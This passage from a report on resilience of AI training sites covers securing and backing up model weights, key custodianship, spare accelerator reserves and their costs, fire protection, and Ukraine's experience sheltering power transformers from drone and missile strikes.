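RAND's advice is in tension with the advice to spread copies across sites. From the second security level up, it advised developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems, warning that a single less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough security. Some of the experts RAND interviewed also wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. More storage sites mean more people with some form of access. RAND was studying theft and deliberately excluded the loss of weights.

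The newest guidance on Level 5 is still a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies. It proposes keeping weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in a single building. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, so that nobody could send out the weights in a reasonable time. People would carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. The enclaves could be in different places, but no network would link them directly.

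These rules forbid the 16-minute transfer. If an owner limits the outgoing connection so that 2 terabytes of weights would take a year to leak (about 63 kilobytes a second), a 12-terabyte checkpoint would take six years to reach the backup site. The owner would have to send drives by courier instead. With a weekly courier and a one-day journey, a strike would lose four and a half days of training on average: half the week between shipments, plus the day in transit. That is much more than with a daily copy over the network, but still small compared with a rebuild that takes months.

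The limit has to reflect what a thief would want, and a thief who only wants to run the model needs neither the optimizer state nor the weights at full precision. Ling-1T's developers trained it with 1-byte numbers, and at that size a trillion weights fit into 1 terabyte.

Thiergart and colleagues' three security goals are secrecy, protection against tampering, and availability, but their draft has no section on backups or recovery. This may be because they began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They plan to add the controls in existing government standards, which do cover backups. Until then, a developer following the draft has to design its own backup system.

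A distant copy could go in a second weight enclave, but that would need shielded rooms, guards and vetted staff. FedRAMP's list similarly requires a backup storage site to match the main site's controls. Meeting that standard is not cheap unless the owner already runs a second secure site. An ordinary warehouse might do for encrypted drives if nobody there can obtain the key. The copy's security would then depend on the encryption and the people who hold the keys, and a thief could keep stolen drives for years in case either failed.

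Code and experiment records are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code or a short conversation can give away a valuable technique. They recommend splitting such knowledge into compartments so that few people see all of it. A complete backup would reunite the compartments, but an owner can back up each one separately, with a different key and different custodians. This makes recovery slower because more people have to take part.

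An owner whose model would be dangerous in the wrong hands should probably accept a higher risk of losing it in order to reduce the risk of theft, because the owner can repeat a lost training run at great expense but cannot get a stolen copy back. For such a model, one well-guarded distant copy may be better than four loosely guarded ones. A developer whose weights are already public can store copies wherever it likes.

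### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a short string of digits, typically 32 bytes. If nobody has the key, even the owner cannot read the file, so a 12-terabyte checkpoint can be lost while its storage is undamaged.

A practical arrangement uses two layers of keys. Each checkpoint has its own key, and a master key encrypts those keys. If the owner needs to change the master key, engineers only have to re-encrypt the checkpoint keys, not the large checkpoint files.

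The master key should not depend on one person. With a split key, each of several custodians holds a share that is useless alone. In one common method, software draws a random parabola whose height at zero is the key and gives each of five custodians a different point on it. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key. Two points fit a parabola for every possible key, so two custodians together learn nothing about the key.

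Suppose each person has a 10% chance of losing a key or share, or of being out of reach after an attack, and a 5% chance of giving it up to a thief. If these risks are unrelated, the illustrative results are:

| Who holds the master key | Chance that it is lost | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 5% |
| Two people, who must both take part | 19% | 0.25% |
| Five people, any three of whom are enough | 0.9% | 0.12% |

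The two-person rule makes theft much harder but nearly doubles the chance of losing the key, from 0.1 to 0.19 (1 − 0.9²). If the key is split among five custodians so that any three can recover it, the owner loses it only if at least three of them fail, and the risks of theft and loss are both lower. In practice the custodians' risks are partly related, since they may work in the same building or travel together, so no place should hold more than two of the five shares. If the owner divides the shares two, two and one among three distant places, at least three will remain after the loss of any one place.

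Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most closely vetted group. They suggest split knowledge of keys, where each custodian holds only a share of a key, as one way to enforce this. For RAND's highest level, the 2024 report went further and listed an "irrecoverable key policy", under which there is no other way to recover a lost key. Such a policy removes a way in that a spy might find, but it leaves the custodians' shares as the only protection against losing the key.

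Hardware can also destroy keys. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to hold some keys in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read, and they allow for chips that erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. Both measures are good defences against theft, but a backup that only those chips can decrypt is lost if they are destroyed, and a nearby explosion might conceivably set off the tamper sensors. A backup therefore needs its own key, which the custodians keep well away from the compute hall.

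### A restore drill

NIST's catalogue includes a test in which staff restore the whole system from backups. FedRAMP's list doesn't include this test in any of the programme's three sets of requirements. The strictest set requires only a test that restores selected functions from a sample of the backup. Restoring a sample can show that a file is readable, but not that training will resume.

For an AI project, a fuller drill might go like this:

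1. Choose a date and forbid the team to use anything at the main site, including its network, passwords and staff.
2. Ask the custodians to produce their shares from wherever they are, and rebuild the master key.
3. Fetch one recent checkpoint, the code, the data and the cluster configuration from the distant store.
4. Decrypt the files and compare each one's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the file does, with a list that the owner keeps separately.
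5. Load the checkpoint on other machines and train for a few hundred steps on the same data as the original run.
6. Compare the model's error at each step with the original log. Small differences are normal on different hardware, but a sudden jump suggests that something is missing or damaged.
7. Record how long each step took, and add the total to the recovery plan.

The drill does not need a full cluster. As an illustration, a 12-terabyte checkpoint would fit in the memory of 63 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each (12,000 ÷ 192), and training would need perhaps twice as many for working space. A developer with tens of thousands of chips can spare a hundred or so for a day. The drill machines must be as secure as the originals because they will hold the real weights.

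It helps to test a saved checkpoint on a different number of machines from the original run, because the cluster available after an attack will probably be a different size. Training software usually splits a checkpoint into pieces, one or more for each accelerator, and engineers may have to divide it again before a smaller cluster can read it. They should find this out before an attack.

The owner can find some faults without a drill. If nobody can name the date of the last full restore, the owner has no good reason to trust the backups. An encryption key kept in the same room or cloud account as the data will probably be lost or stolen along with it. A map may show that the supposedly distant copies are all within range of the same attacker or depend on the same power station. The owner should also check whether one administrator can delete every copy. NIST's catalogue includes a control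 that requires two people to approve the deletion of backups, but again none of FedRAMP's sets of requirements includes it.

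## Spare accelerators and the ones already installed

A project needs accelerators to use its restored files, and accelerators are the most expensive equipment on the site. An owner can have more of them working after an attack by keeping spares or by losing fewer of the installed ones. Most large operators already keep spares, but for everyday breakdowns.

### Spares for everyday breakdowns

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78% of the stops. The paper's estimate for 100,000 GPUs is a failure every 18 minutes, while *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of 30 minutes. Scaling up the smaller job's stop rate gives about 29 stops a day, or one every 50 minutes, if each server holds eight GPUs (12,500 servers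 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000). The estimates differ almost threefold, but all of them imply dozens of interruptions a day.

Far fewer of these failures require a new part. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs. Only 8 led to a component being replaced, and only one of those replacements was for a failed GPU. That cluster was small and its chips were old. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5% of hardware failed each month on IBM's AI clusters, and many of the failed machines needed vendor repairs.

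Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, report that the best cloud providers, with clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs, keep 2 to 6% of their servers ready to swap in. A rough calculation gives a similar share. If 2 to 5% of servers fail each month and each is away for a month, then 2 to 5% are away at any time. A month may be too long an estimate for most repairs, but the owner does not fully control the wait. *SIGMA* (2025) found that it depended mainly on the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule.

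*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes how operators arrange spare servers. Some join the training job as extra members and take over at once when another server fails. Others stand by with the power on. The rest run unrelated work until the training job needs them.

None of this helps much if a missile hits the hall, because the spares are plugged in beside the machines they replace. An owner who wants accelerators to survive an attack has to store them somewhere else and bar engineers from borrowing them. At IBM's failure rates, a 5% reserve would last one to two and a half months if engineers drew on it for every breakdown and nobody refilled it.

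### What a usable reserve contains

Spare accelerators are best kept as complete racks, because loose chips would be nearly useless. NVIDIA, the main supplier, now sells racks in which 72 GPUs work as one machine, and Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) explain in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* that a single faulty component can take the whole rack out of service.

The current model, the GB300 NVL72, has 18 trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays that link the GPUs to one another, according to Lenovo Press. Up to eight power shelves feed a metal bar that carries current to the trays. To run as part of a cluster, each stored rack also needs:

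- network cards, optical transceivers and cables that match the site's switches
- hoses and fittings that match the site's cooling pipes, and coolant of the right composition
- a few spares of its own, such as a switch tray and pump cartridges, as Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* advises (Introl, a vendor, gives a lead time of six weeks for the switch tray)
- a firmware package that works with the rest of the cluster.

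Firmware for the spare racks is easy to forget. If the versions on the trays, switches and network cards don't match, a rack will not work properly. NVIDIA shipped some earlier racks six or seven months before it released the firmware that made them stable, so a reserve left untouched since delivery may contain faults that engineers have long since fixed elsewhere. Staff should update the stored firmware package whenever they update the cluster, and occasionally start up a sample rack.

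Nanos, Nishball and Shen list ten steps for bringing a rack into service. Technicians align the connectors, switch on the power, connect the management network, install matching firmware, start the switch trays and calibrate the links between GPUs. Then they install the operating system, check that all 72 GPUs can reach one another, join the rack to the cluster's network and run stress tests. If calibration fails, they may have to start over. Providers told them that this takes from nine hours to several days. If each rack took one crew three days, five crews would need 42 days to start 70 racks (70 × 3 ÷ 5).

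The racks also need a place to run. A GB300 rack draws 132 to 140 kilowatts and weighs nearly 4,000 pounds, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). Seventy of them need up to 9.8 megawatts (70 × 140 kW) and matching liquid cooling. Yandex says its supercomputers survived, but they still had to wait for a new location. An owner can avoid that wait by keeping empty rack positions, already connected to power and cooling, in the halls most likely to survive.

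Replacement accelerators also need to match the old equipment. Data Gravity expects racks of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, to draw about 250 kilowatts, so a replacement ordered after an attack may not fit a position built for the older model.

Customs can delay the return of a reserve stored abroad. The Indian hardware vendor RDP warns that a tray stuck in customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. A two-week delay is tolerable if the reserve saves months.

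### How much a 5% reserve buys

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster with about 83,000 GPUs. In a somewhat larger cluster, with 100,000 accelerators split equally among four halls, a 5% reserve is 5,000 accelerators, or about 70 racks of 72. If an attack destroys one hall, the reserve replaces a fifth of its 25,000 accelerators and raises the site from 75% of its capacity to 80%. Replacing the whole hall would take 348 racks.

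Rack prices depend on the buyer. Data Gravity, a newsletter that examined recent purchase orders, puts a GB300 rack at just under $5.0 million, or about $69,000 per GPU, for small orders. Installing the rack in an existing building raises the total to about $5.7 million. For the largest cloud companies, Morgan Stanley estimates about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein expects the Vera Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The totals below are illustrative and exclude installation.

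| Rack and estimate | Price per rack | 70 racks | 348 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, largest buyers | $4.0 million | $280 million | $1.4 billion |
| GB300, small orders | $5.0 million | $350 million | $1.7 billion |
| Vera Rubin, Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | $546 million | $2.7 billion |
| Vera Rubin, Bernstein | $9.1 million | $637 million | $3.2 billion |

How much time a reserve saves depends on the lead time for new racks, for which public figures are poor. Hyperstack gives 36 to 52 weeks for data-centre GPUs and a reported 18 months for the largest cloud companies' allocations of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. It blames shortages of memory and chip-packaging capacity. But Hyperstack rents out GPUs and benefits if buying them looks slow, so a written quotation would be a better basis for planning.

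If new racks take 52 weeks (364 days) to arrive and the reserve takes five days to fetch, the stored racks arrive 359 days sooner. That saves about 18 compute-days for the whole site (0.05 × 359). Without the reserve, the site would lose about 91 compute-days waiting for a new hall's worth of accelerators (0.25 × 364), so the reserve avoids about a fifth of the loss. With an 18-month lead time, it saves about 27 compute-days.

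The reserve lets an owner who needs 80% of capacity reach it about a year sooner. An owner who needs 90% gains nothing, because the site still has to wait for another 10,000 accelerators from the factory. An owner who can manage with 75% does not need the reserve.

### What it costs to leave chips idle

A stored accelerator loses value at nearly the rate of a working one. Depreciated over five years, which Data Gravity considers typical for large cloud companies, $350 million of racks loses an average of $70 million a year. Market value may fall faster than that. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports measurements in which early samples of Vera Rubin running a trained model did five times as much work per dollar as the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. If that holds generally, about $70 million of new racks could do the work of $350 million of GB200 racks.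 NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell needs.

Rental prices show the same decline. On 6 November 2026 the rental company Spheron charged $10.25 an hour for a Blackwell GPU and $2.98 for the previous generation's H100.

The owner also gives up the work that the reserve could have done. Over a year, 5,040 accelerators could run for 44 million hours (5,040 × 8,760). At the $4.00 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives as the retail price of a GB200, those hours would be worth about $177 million. Not running the racks saves about $22 million, based on Data Gravity's figure of roughly $318,000 a year for each rack's space and power, so the net loss is about $155 million.

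Adding the $70 million to the $155 million would count much of the same money twice, because rental income has to cover the chips' fall in value. An owner deciding whether to buy extra chips for storage should count the fall in value, interest and the cost of storage, while one deciding whether to store chips or run them should count the lost work.

Each year the reserve sits in storage, the owner gives up 5,040 accelerator-years of work. If an attack comes and new racks take a year to arrive, the reserve provides almost exactly the same amount. Storing it therefore produces a net gain in computing only if the attack happens within about a year of the purchase. If attacks come once in ten years on average, the owner gives up about ten hours of computing for every hour saved. With a lead time of 18 months, the ratio is still nearly seven to one.

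Some owners may reasonably accept that ratio. Computing may be worth far more in the months after an attack than in peacetime, for example to a government that relies on one model for defence, or to a company that would lose its customers if its capacity fell below a certain level. A buyer cut off by export controls may not be able to order replacements at any price, which makes the lead time effectively endless.

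A growing developer can at least keep its reserve from becoming outdated. If new racks arrive every quarter, it can hold each delivery in the sheltered store for three months and install it when the next one arrives. The reserve is then never more than a quarter old, but one batch is always idle, and the arrangement works only while deliveries continue.

### A second site, priority delivery or borrowed machines

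The simplest way to avoid paying for idle accelerators is to run the same 5,040 at another site. They can serve customers or run experiments until an attack, then switch to whatever work matters most. At the average American building cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, a 9.8-megawatt hall for them would cost about $115 million. Stored racks also need a powered hall eventually, but they can go into positions the owner has left empty in the surviving halls.

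Stored racks are easier to shelter than working ones, but a rival has little reason to attack an ordinary, distant site that holds a twentieth of the owner's chips.

Running one training job across both sites is harder. Salpekar and colleagues split a job into identical copies of the model, placed the copies in different buildings, and let the others continue when one failed. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, and they calculate that it would raise the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. In principle, this could also keep a job going after losing a building. However, their buildings were close together on one fast network, and they designed the method for failed servers and GPUs, not for the sudden loss of thousands of machines. A distant site is probably better used for separate jobs.

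Under a priority-delivery contract, the supplier would promise to move the owner to the front of the queue after an attack, so no spare accelerators would sit idle. If, for example, this cut a 364-day wait to four months (122 days), all 25,000 replacements would arrive 242 days sooner and the site would save about 60 compute-days (0.25 × 242), more than three times as many as the reserve saves. However, no accelerator maker appears to advertise such a contract, and a supplier with a full order book would have to delay other customers' orders to honour it. A large customer might negotiate one privately.

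Renting can replace even more chips, if any are available. According to the vendor GMI Cloud, customers rent a connected rack rather than loose cards, and delivery times for the same model can differ by weeks between providers. Suppose an owner gets 25,000 accelerators after six weeks and keeps them for the remaining 322 days. Those 193 million accelerator-hours would cost about $770 million at $4.00 an hour, or about $2 billion at the $10.50 list price given by Data Gravity. The owner pays only if the attack happens. If the chance of an attack is one in ten each year, the expected cost at the lower price is about $77 million a year, not much more than the yearly fall in value of a reserve that replaces a fifth as many chips.

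| Option (illustrative) | Accelerators | Days sooner than new racks | Compute-days saved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reserve | 5,000 | 359 | 18 | $70 million a year in lost value |
| Same chips at a second site | 5,000 | 364 | 18 | $115 million once for the building |
| Priority delivery in four months | 25,000 | 242 | 60 | Fee unknown |
| Rented machines after six weeks | 25,000 | 322 | 80 | $770 million or more, only after an attack |

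The table leaves out installation time, which would favour the second site and the rented machines a little more.

Renting works badly when many developers need it at once, and a war that destroys one developer's hall may send its neighbours to the same few providers on the same day. Renting also means putting the model weights on machines that another company's staff can reach. For most owners, a second site looks better than a stored reserve, with a rental agreement signed in advance to cover the remaining shortfall. A stored reserve makes most sense for an owner who can't get accelerators from any supplier or lender, or whose possible sites are all within the attacker's range.

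### Saving the installed accelerators

Each tenth of the hall that survives contains 2,500 accelerators, so modest building work can save more chips than are in the reserve. Fire protection is the obvious place to start, because fire can destroy machines that the explosion didn't damage.

In June 2026 a fire broke out at a data centre in New Delhi. The Telegraph India's *Tata unit says ‘extensive damage’ after Delhi data centre fire* describes television pictures of collapsed ceiling panels and server racks that appeared completely burnt. But Business Today's *Delhi data centre fire raises fears of data loss, disrupts cloud services* reports that, in the operator's preliminary assessment, the damage was largely confined to one data hall and its supporting equipment, and that the rest of the building kept running. The operator had a commercial interest in saying so, and nobody has published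 a full investigation, but the case suggests that dividing a data centre into separate halls can limit the damage from a severe fire.

The same principle works inside a large hall. If fire-resistant walls divide 25,000 accelerators into four compartments of 6,250, a fire that stays in one compartment spares 18,750 accelerators, which would cost about $1.3 billion to replace at $69,000 each. Even if the fire spreads to three compartments, the 6,250 accelerators in the fourth outnumber the 5% reserve. The walls also stop some fragments, but a large missile warhead may well knock down those nearest to it, so compartments help most against drones and debris.

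Pipes, power cables and thousands of network fibres have to pass through the walls between compartments, so builders need to seal every opening with fire-resistant material to keep fire from spreading. Each compartment should also have its own air supply, since smoke can travel through a shared one. Delhi's fire authorities said the fire there occurred in lithium battery units, which is a good reason to put batteries in a separate fire-resistant room.

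Smoke detectors help less after an explosion than in an ordinary fire. Lee (2026), in *Keeping business flowing*, summarises a 2015 argument by Stefano Valdrighi, then at Siemens, that data-centre fires typically smoulder for a long time before flames appear. An explosion skips the smouldering stage, though detectors may still catch embers above a ceiling or under a floor several rooms away, if enough detectors survive.

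Water can ruin machines that the fire doesn't reach, as it did in some of Amazon's Gulf buildings. Sprinklers are still necessary, but engineers can limit the flooding. The pipes can stay empty until a detector senses fire, so that a pipe broken by the blast does not soak the hall. Separate valves for each compartment keep sprinkler water out of the compartments that are not burning, and valves that close when the pressure drops limit coolant leaks. Drains and raised racks keep water away from the electronics. The owner can agree in advance with the local fire service on where hoses should and should not be used.

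Wet or sooty machines get worse with time. Chusavitin, a Russian expert quoted on the platform MirTesen, explained that smoke, soot, heat and water can damage servers that the flames never reached. Moisture and dirt corrode the components, and the faults may not appear until the machines are back in use. Crews should ideally cut the power, remove the water and start drying within hours, but after an attack they may have to wait days or weeks for permission to enter. Gravity drains, automatic power cut-offs and dehumidifiers that staff can start from outside are therefore more useful than a contract with a cleaning company, though the owner should have that as well.

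Owners rarely publish how many machines they saved after a fire or flood, so planners have no reliable salvage rate. They can instead calculate the rate at which salvage would match the spare reserve. If fire destroys half of the hall and smoke and water reach the other 12,500 accelerators, salvaging 40% of those would yield 5,000, as many as the whole reserve. Whether 40% is realistic depends on how soon drying begins and how much soot got in.

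An owner could also store only the cheap parts of the rack and count on salvaging the expensive ones. Data Gravity estimates that the compute trays make up about 87% of a GB300 rack's price. The remaining 13%, which includes the switch trays, cables, power shelves and frame, comes to about $650,000 per rack, or $46 million for 70 racks, compared with $350 million for 70 complete ones. If a rack's cabling is ruined but its compute trays survive, technicians can dry and test the trays and install them in a stored rack. The plan fails if the trays burn, or if NVIDIA and its partners will not sell racks without them.

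Salvaged machines should not go straight back into the main training job. Pattabiraman and colleagues note that a small share of servers causes most of the repeated failures, and that one failure stops the entire job. If 75,000 undamaged accelerators, with eight per server, failed at the rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, they would cause about 22 interruptions a day. Adding 5,000 salvaged ones that fail ten times as often would cause another 14. The owner would have 7% more accelerators but two-thirds more interruptions. Until salvaged machines have run for some weeks without trouble, they are better used on small, separate jobs, where a fault stops only one server's work.

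## Transformers, backup power and cooling

The power and cooling equipment outside the halls is exposed, and some of it takes longer to replace than the accelerators it serves. Transformers are the worst case. Most large ones are filled with oil that cools and insulates the windings but also burns. Vitalii Zaichenko, head of Ukraine's state grid operator Ukrenergo, says a transformer ignites at once when a drone hits it, according to Fakty's *Будівництво захисних споруд для енергооб’єктів України триває* (2026).

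Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* explains that a large transformer that burns is hard to replace because engineers have to design, test and certify each one separately. These units often weigh between 100 and 400 tons, and the United States has only about ten railcars that can carry the heaviest, so transport alone can add months. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts would probably use several smaller transformers that can travel by road, but it would wait in a similar queue for them. Other data centres are making the queues for electrical equipment longer. Penrod (2026), in *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, reports that the American supplier Hubbell sold over 80% more to data centres in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

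### Lead times in 2026

The most widely quoted lead time for power transformers is a US average of 128 weeks, from a survey in the second quarter of 2025 that Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) summarises. Newer estimates vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest, and forecasts that a lot of new factory capacity will open this year. PwC analysts cited in pv magazine (2026) put the lead time for high-capacity units at up to four years.

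Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because their rules exclude unfamiliar suppliers. Tarver would benefit if utilities believed him, and POWER's reporter found the claim hard to check. An AI developer buying for itself may have fewer of these rules, so it is worth asking him or a competitor for a written quotation.

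*Supply chain* (2026), by the consultancy Linesight, gives regional figures for the other equipment. Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that connect equipment and cut off faults, has become somewhat easier to get, but large generators have not.

| Equipment | Lead time | Region and source |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | United States, mid-2025, Wood Mackenzie |
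| Large generators | 100–105 weeks | Americas, Linesight |
| Large generators | 85–90 weeks | Gulf and Asia-Pacific, Linesight |
| Switchgear and battery systems | low 30s to 40 weeks | Americas, Linesight |
| Air-cooled chillers | 36–40 weeks | Europe, Linesight |

Lead times for individual orders can differ a lot from these figures. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says medium-voltage switchgear in North America can take up to 80 weeks, twice the top of Linesight's range. By contrast, Data Center Frontier's *Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy* reports that the generator maker Generac claims to deliver packaged units in under 50 weeks. None of these figures accounts for wartime demand.

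### N+1 redundancy

Data-centre engineers already guard against ordinary breakdowns by installing more equipment than the site needs. If a site needs N units to run, an N+1 design has one more, so any single unit can fail or be shut down for maintenance without stopping the work. A 2N design has two complete sets, either of which can run the whole site.

Suppose a site needs three transformers, and each is out of service 2% of the time for reasons unrelated to the others. With only three installed, the site is short of power 5.9% of the time (1 − 0.98³). With a fourth, it is short only when at least two are out together, which happens about 0.23% of the time (1 − 0.98⁴ − 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³), or about 25 times less often.

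The extra transformer helps against an attack only if it stands well away from the others or behind a fire wall, because burning oil may spread from one to the next. On a site with enough room, spacing the transformers apart takes some land and cable and is probably the cheapest protection available. There is also no spare whenever one unit is out for maintenance, so an owner who expects an attack should postpone routine work on transformers.

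### Ukraine's three levels of protection

Ukraine has tested partial protection on a larger scale than anyone else. *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the outlet Business Censor, traces the programme back to October 2022, when massive Russian strikes on high-voltage substations began. They led to the only full blackout in Ukraine's history. In the summer of 2023 the government divided 85 substations between two builders. Ukrenergo took 63, and the state's Restoration Agency took 22. The government also defined three levels of protection:

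- Level I uses sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with earth or stone) to stop fragments.
- Level II is a concrete structure around a transformer that can withstand attack drones.
- Level III is a much larger permanent structure meant to withstand direct hits by individual missiles.

A single substation can cover several dozen hectares, far too much to enclose. The government therefore planned Levels II and III only for high-power autotransformers, which are large transformers whose high- and low-voltage sides share a winding, and left the rest of each substation in the open. Autotransformers are the most valuable equipment in a substation, difficult to replace, and few in number. Ukrenergo has 160 to 180 large transformers in territory that Ukraine controls, according to its former head Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers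 with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025).

Level I came first and worked reasonably well against Russian missiles that landed somewhere on the grounds and threw out fragments. Zaichenko says it stopped being enough once drones began hitting the transformers themselves.

### What the shelters cost

Costs differ greatly between the two builders. The dollar figures below are approximate, at 44 hryvnias (UAH) to the dollar.

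| Protection | Builder | Cost in hryvnias | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level II, one large transformer | Ukrenergo | about 120 million | $2.7 million |
| Level II, one large transformer | Restoration Agency | 200–500 million | $4.5–11.4 million |
| Level II, typical contract at a small regional substation | Restoration Agency | 60–63 million | $1.4 million |
| Level III, one substation | Restoration Agency | about 4.5 billion | $100 million |

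The Level III figure is an average over 22 contracts worth UAH 98.26 billion. For Level II, a temporary investigative commission of the Ukrainian parliament found that Ukrenergo's prices were generally in line with the market and the agency's were three to four times higher. According to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*, energy minister Denys Shmyhal says one Level II shelter costs less than $3 million. That fits Ukrenergo's average but not the cost of the agency's large shelters.

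Shmyhal also argues that a shelter costs less than a single Patriot interceptor missile, which costs about $3 million, and that shooting down a ballistic missile takes several interceptors. The comparison is a little loose because a Patriot battery protects everything around it, including people, while a Level II shelter protects one transformer and was designed for drones. But an AI developer generally cannot buy a Patriot battery, whereas it can build a shelter.

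Level III has produced nothing usable so far. By October 2025 none of the 22 structures was complete, and work had been at a standstill for nearly a year. UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun* (2024) reports that Shmyhal, then prime minister, called the whole idea an "absolute experiment" in September 2024. Foreign partners saw no point in continuing at every site at once. The agency's accounts show that it spent about UAH 16 billion on Level III in 2023 and 2025 (8.39 + 7.57 billion). Even if all of its 2024 spending went to Level II, it spent more on the unfinished missile shelters than on the drone shelters that now work (4.66 + 2.4 + 4.76 = 11.8 billion). In April 2026 Zaichenko said the Level III sites were at most 80% ready. Telegraf's *Захисту енергетики від ракет не буде* (2026) reports that the agency signed no Level III contracts in 2025 or 2026.

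Even Level II protection took the agency two years for 46 items at its 22 substations, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations, plans protection for 120 more* (2026). Ukrenergo blamed its own delays on new data from the military and comments from the emergency service. Ukrenergo and the service did not agree on a full list of requirements until August 2024. Later shelters for smaller transformers went up faster. They are about three storeys tall, while most of the large shelters are seven or eight. Construction began in November 2025, and by mid-2026 the agency reported the main work finished at 110 facilities. It had meant to finish 120 by March, but its contractors were working under bombardment. The agency's head, Serhii Sukhomlyn, said in Radio Svoboda's *Будуємо другий рівень захисту на 120 об’єктах* that it had replaced the contractor as many as five times at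 some sites.

In peacetime, a data-centre owner can avoid most of these delays by agreeing the design with the fire service first and building the shelters at the same time as the substation.

### How well the shelters have survived

Officials say Level II protection has worked well. Shmyhal told parliament that some shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits, as well as missile strikes, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Zaichenko knows of one substation whose shelter took more than 20 hits. Sukhomlyn said that on some days up to 12 drones hit the agency's sites directly and that "not a single transformer was destroyed".

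According to the parliamentary commission, 25 autotransformers were running inside the agency's shelters by October 2025, and an attack had destroyed one of them. The commission also recorded one direct hit in which a missile penetrated a Level II structure and destroyed the transformer inside. Several other transformers were lost at sites where the shelters were unfinished.

Sukhomlyn's wording might explain the difference, but timing cannot, since he repeated his claim months after the commission's cut-off date. In NV's report he was talking about days of heavy drone attacks, so a transformer lost to a missile would not contradict him. Radio Svoboda first paraphrases him as saying that no protected transformer was "fully" destroyed, which would leave room for badly damaged ones, but then quotes him directly without "fully" and with direct missile hits included. The agency may also not count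 transformers whose shelters were incomplete. Until somebody publishes the incident records, a planner should use the commission's figure.

Ukrenergo had another 44 autotransformers running under shelter at the time, so the two builders had 69 between them. The commission called the missile penetration the only recorded case. If the agency's loss was that case, one of the 69 sheltered transformers was lost (1.4%); if it had another cause, two were lost (2.9%). These percentages don't measure how often a shelter fails when attacked, because nobody has published how many of the 69 took a direct hit, or from what. The agency says its shelters withstood strikes at more than 14 substations.

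Nearly all the favourable claims come from people who built the shelters or paid for them. The main exception is the commission, whose chairman, Oleksii Kucherenko, belongs to an opposition party and wanted law enforcement to investigate the agency's prices. He had little reason to flatter the programme, so his commission's report of only one penetration is better evidence for Level II than anything the ministers have said.

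By the end of October 2026 Ukraine had 235 structures of this kind, and Shmyhal knew of only one ballistic missile hit on a protected facility in six months, according to UA.News' *In the past six months, only one instance of a ballistic attack*. He did not say whether the equipment inside survived. Russia had also turned much of its fire on smaller substations, as The Straits Times' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026) documents, which may help explain the low number.

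Sukhomlyn himself says that shelters designed for drones would not survive a pair of ballistic missiles. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that Level II protects against drones and fragments, but it provides little evidence about missiles.

A substation can stop working even if its transformer survives. In another speech, reported by Interfax-Ukraine, Shmyhal said Russia had made more than 350 strikes on the energy system since September 2026 and hit over 800 pieces of equipment. Yaroslav Ponomarenko of Ukrenergo told Novyny.LIVE (2026) that some parts of a substation cannot be enclosed in concrete for technical reasons. Others can, such as the relay panels, which detect faults and control the breakers. These panels usually sit in their own building, and the substation stops without them. Ukrenergo has put one such building underground and is doing the same at other sites. It has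 also started building "Level II-plus" protection, which covers the main control nodes as well as the transformers. Its engineers evidently decided that sheltering only the transformers was not enough.

The nets and cables around the shelters also need upkeep. They stop a drone before it reaches the concrete, so the concrete takes only the blast, and crews have to restore them after attacks, as Sukhomlyn explains in Delo.ua's *В некоторые подстанции "Укрэнерго" попадало до 10 "шахедов", но они выдержали*. An owner should therefore store spare netting along with the spare transformers.

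### Why an AI site cannot copy Ukraine exactly

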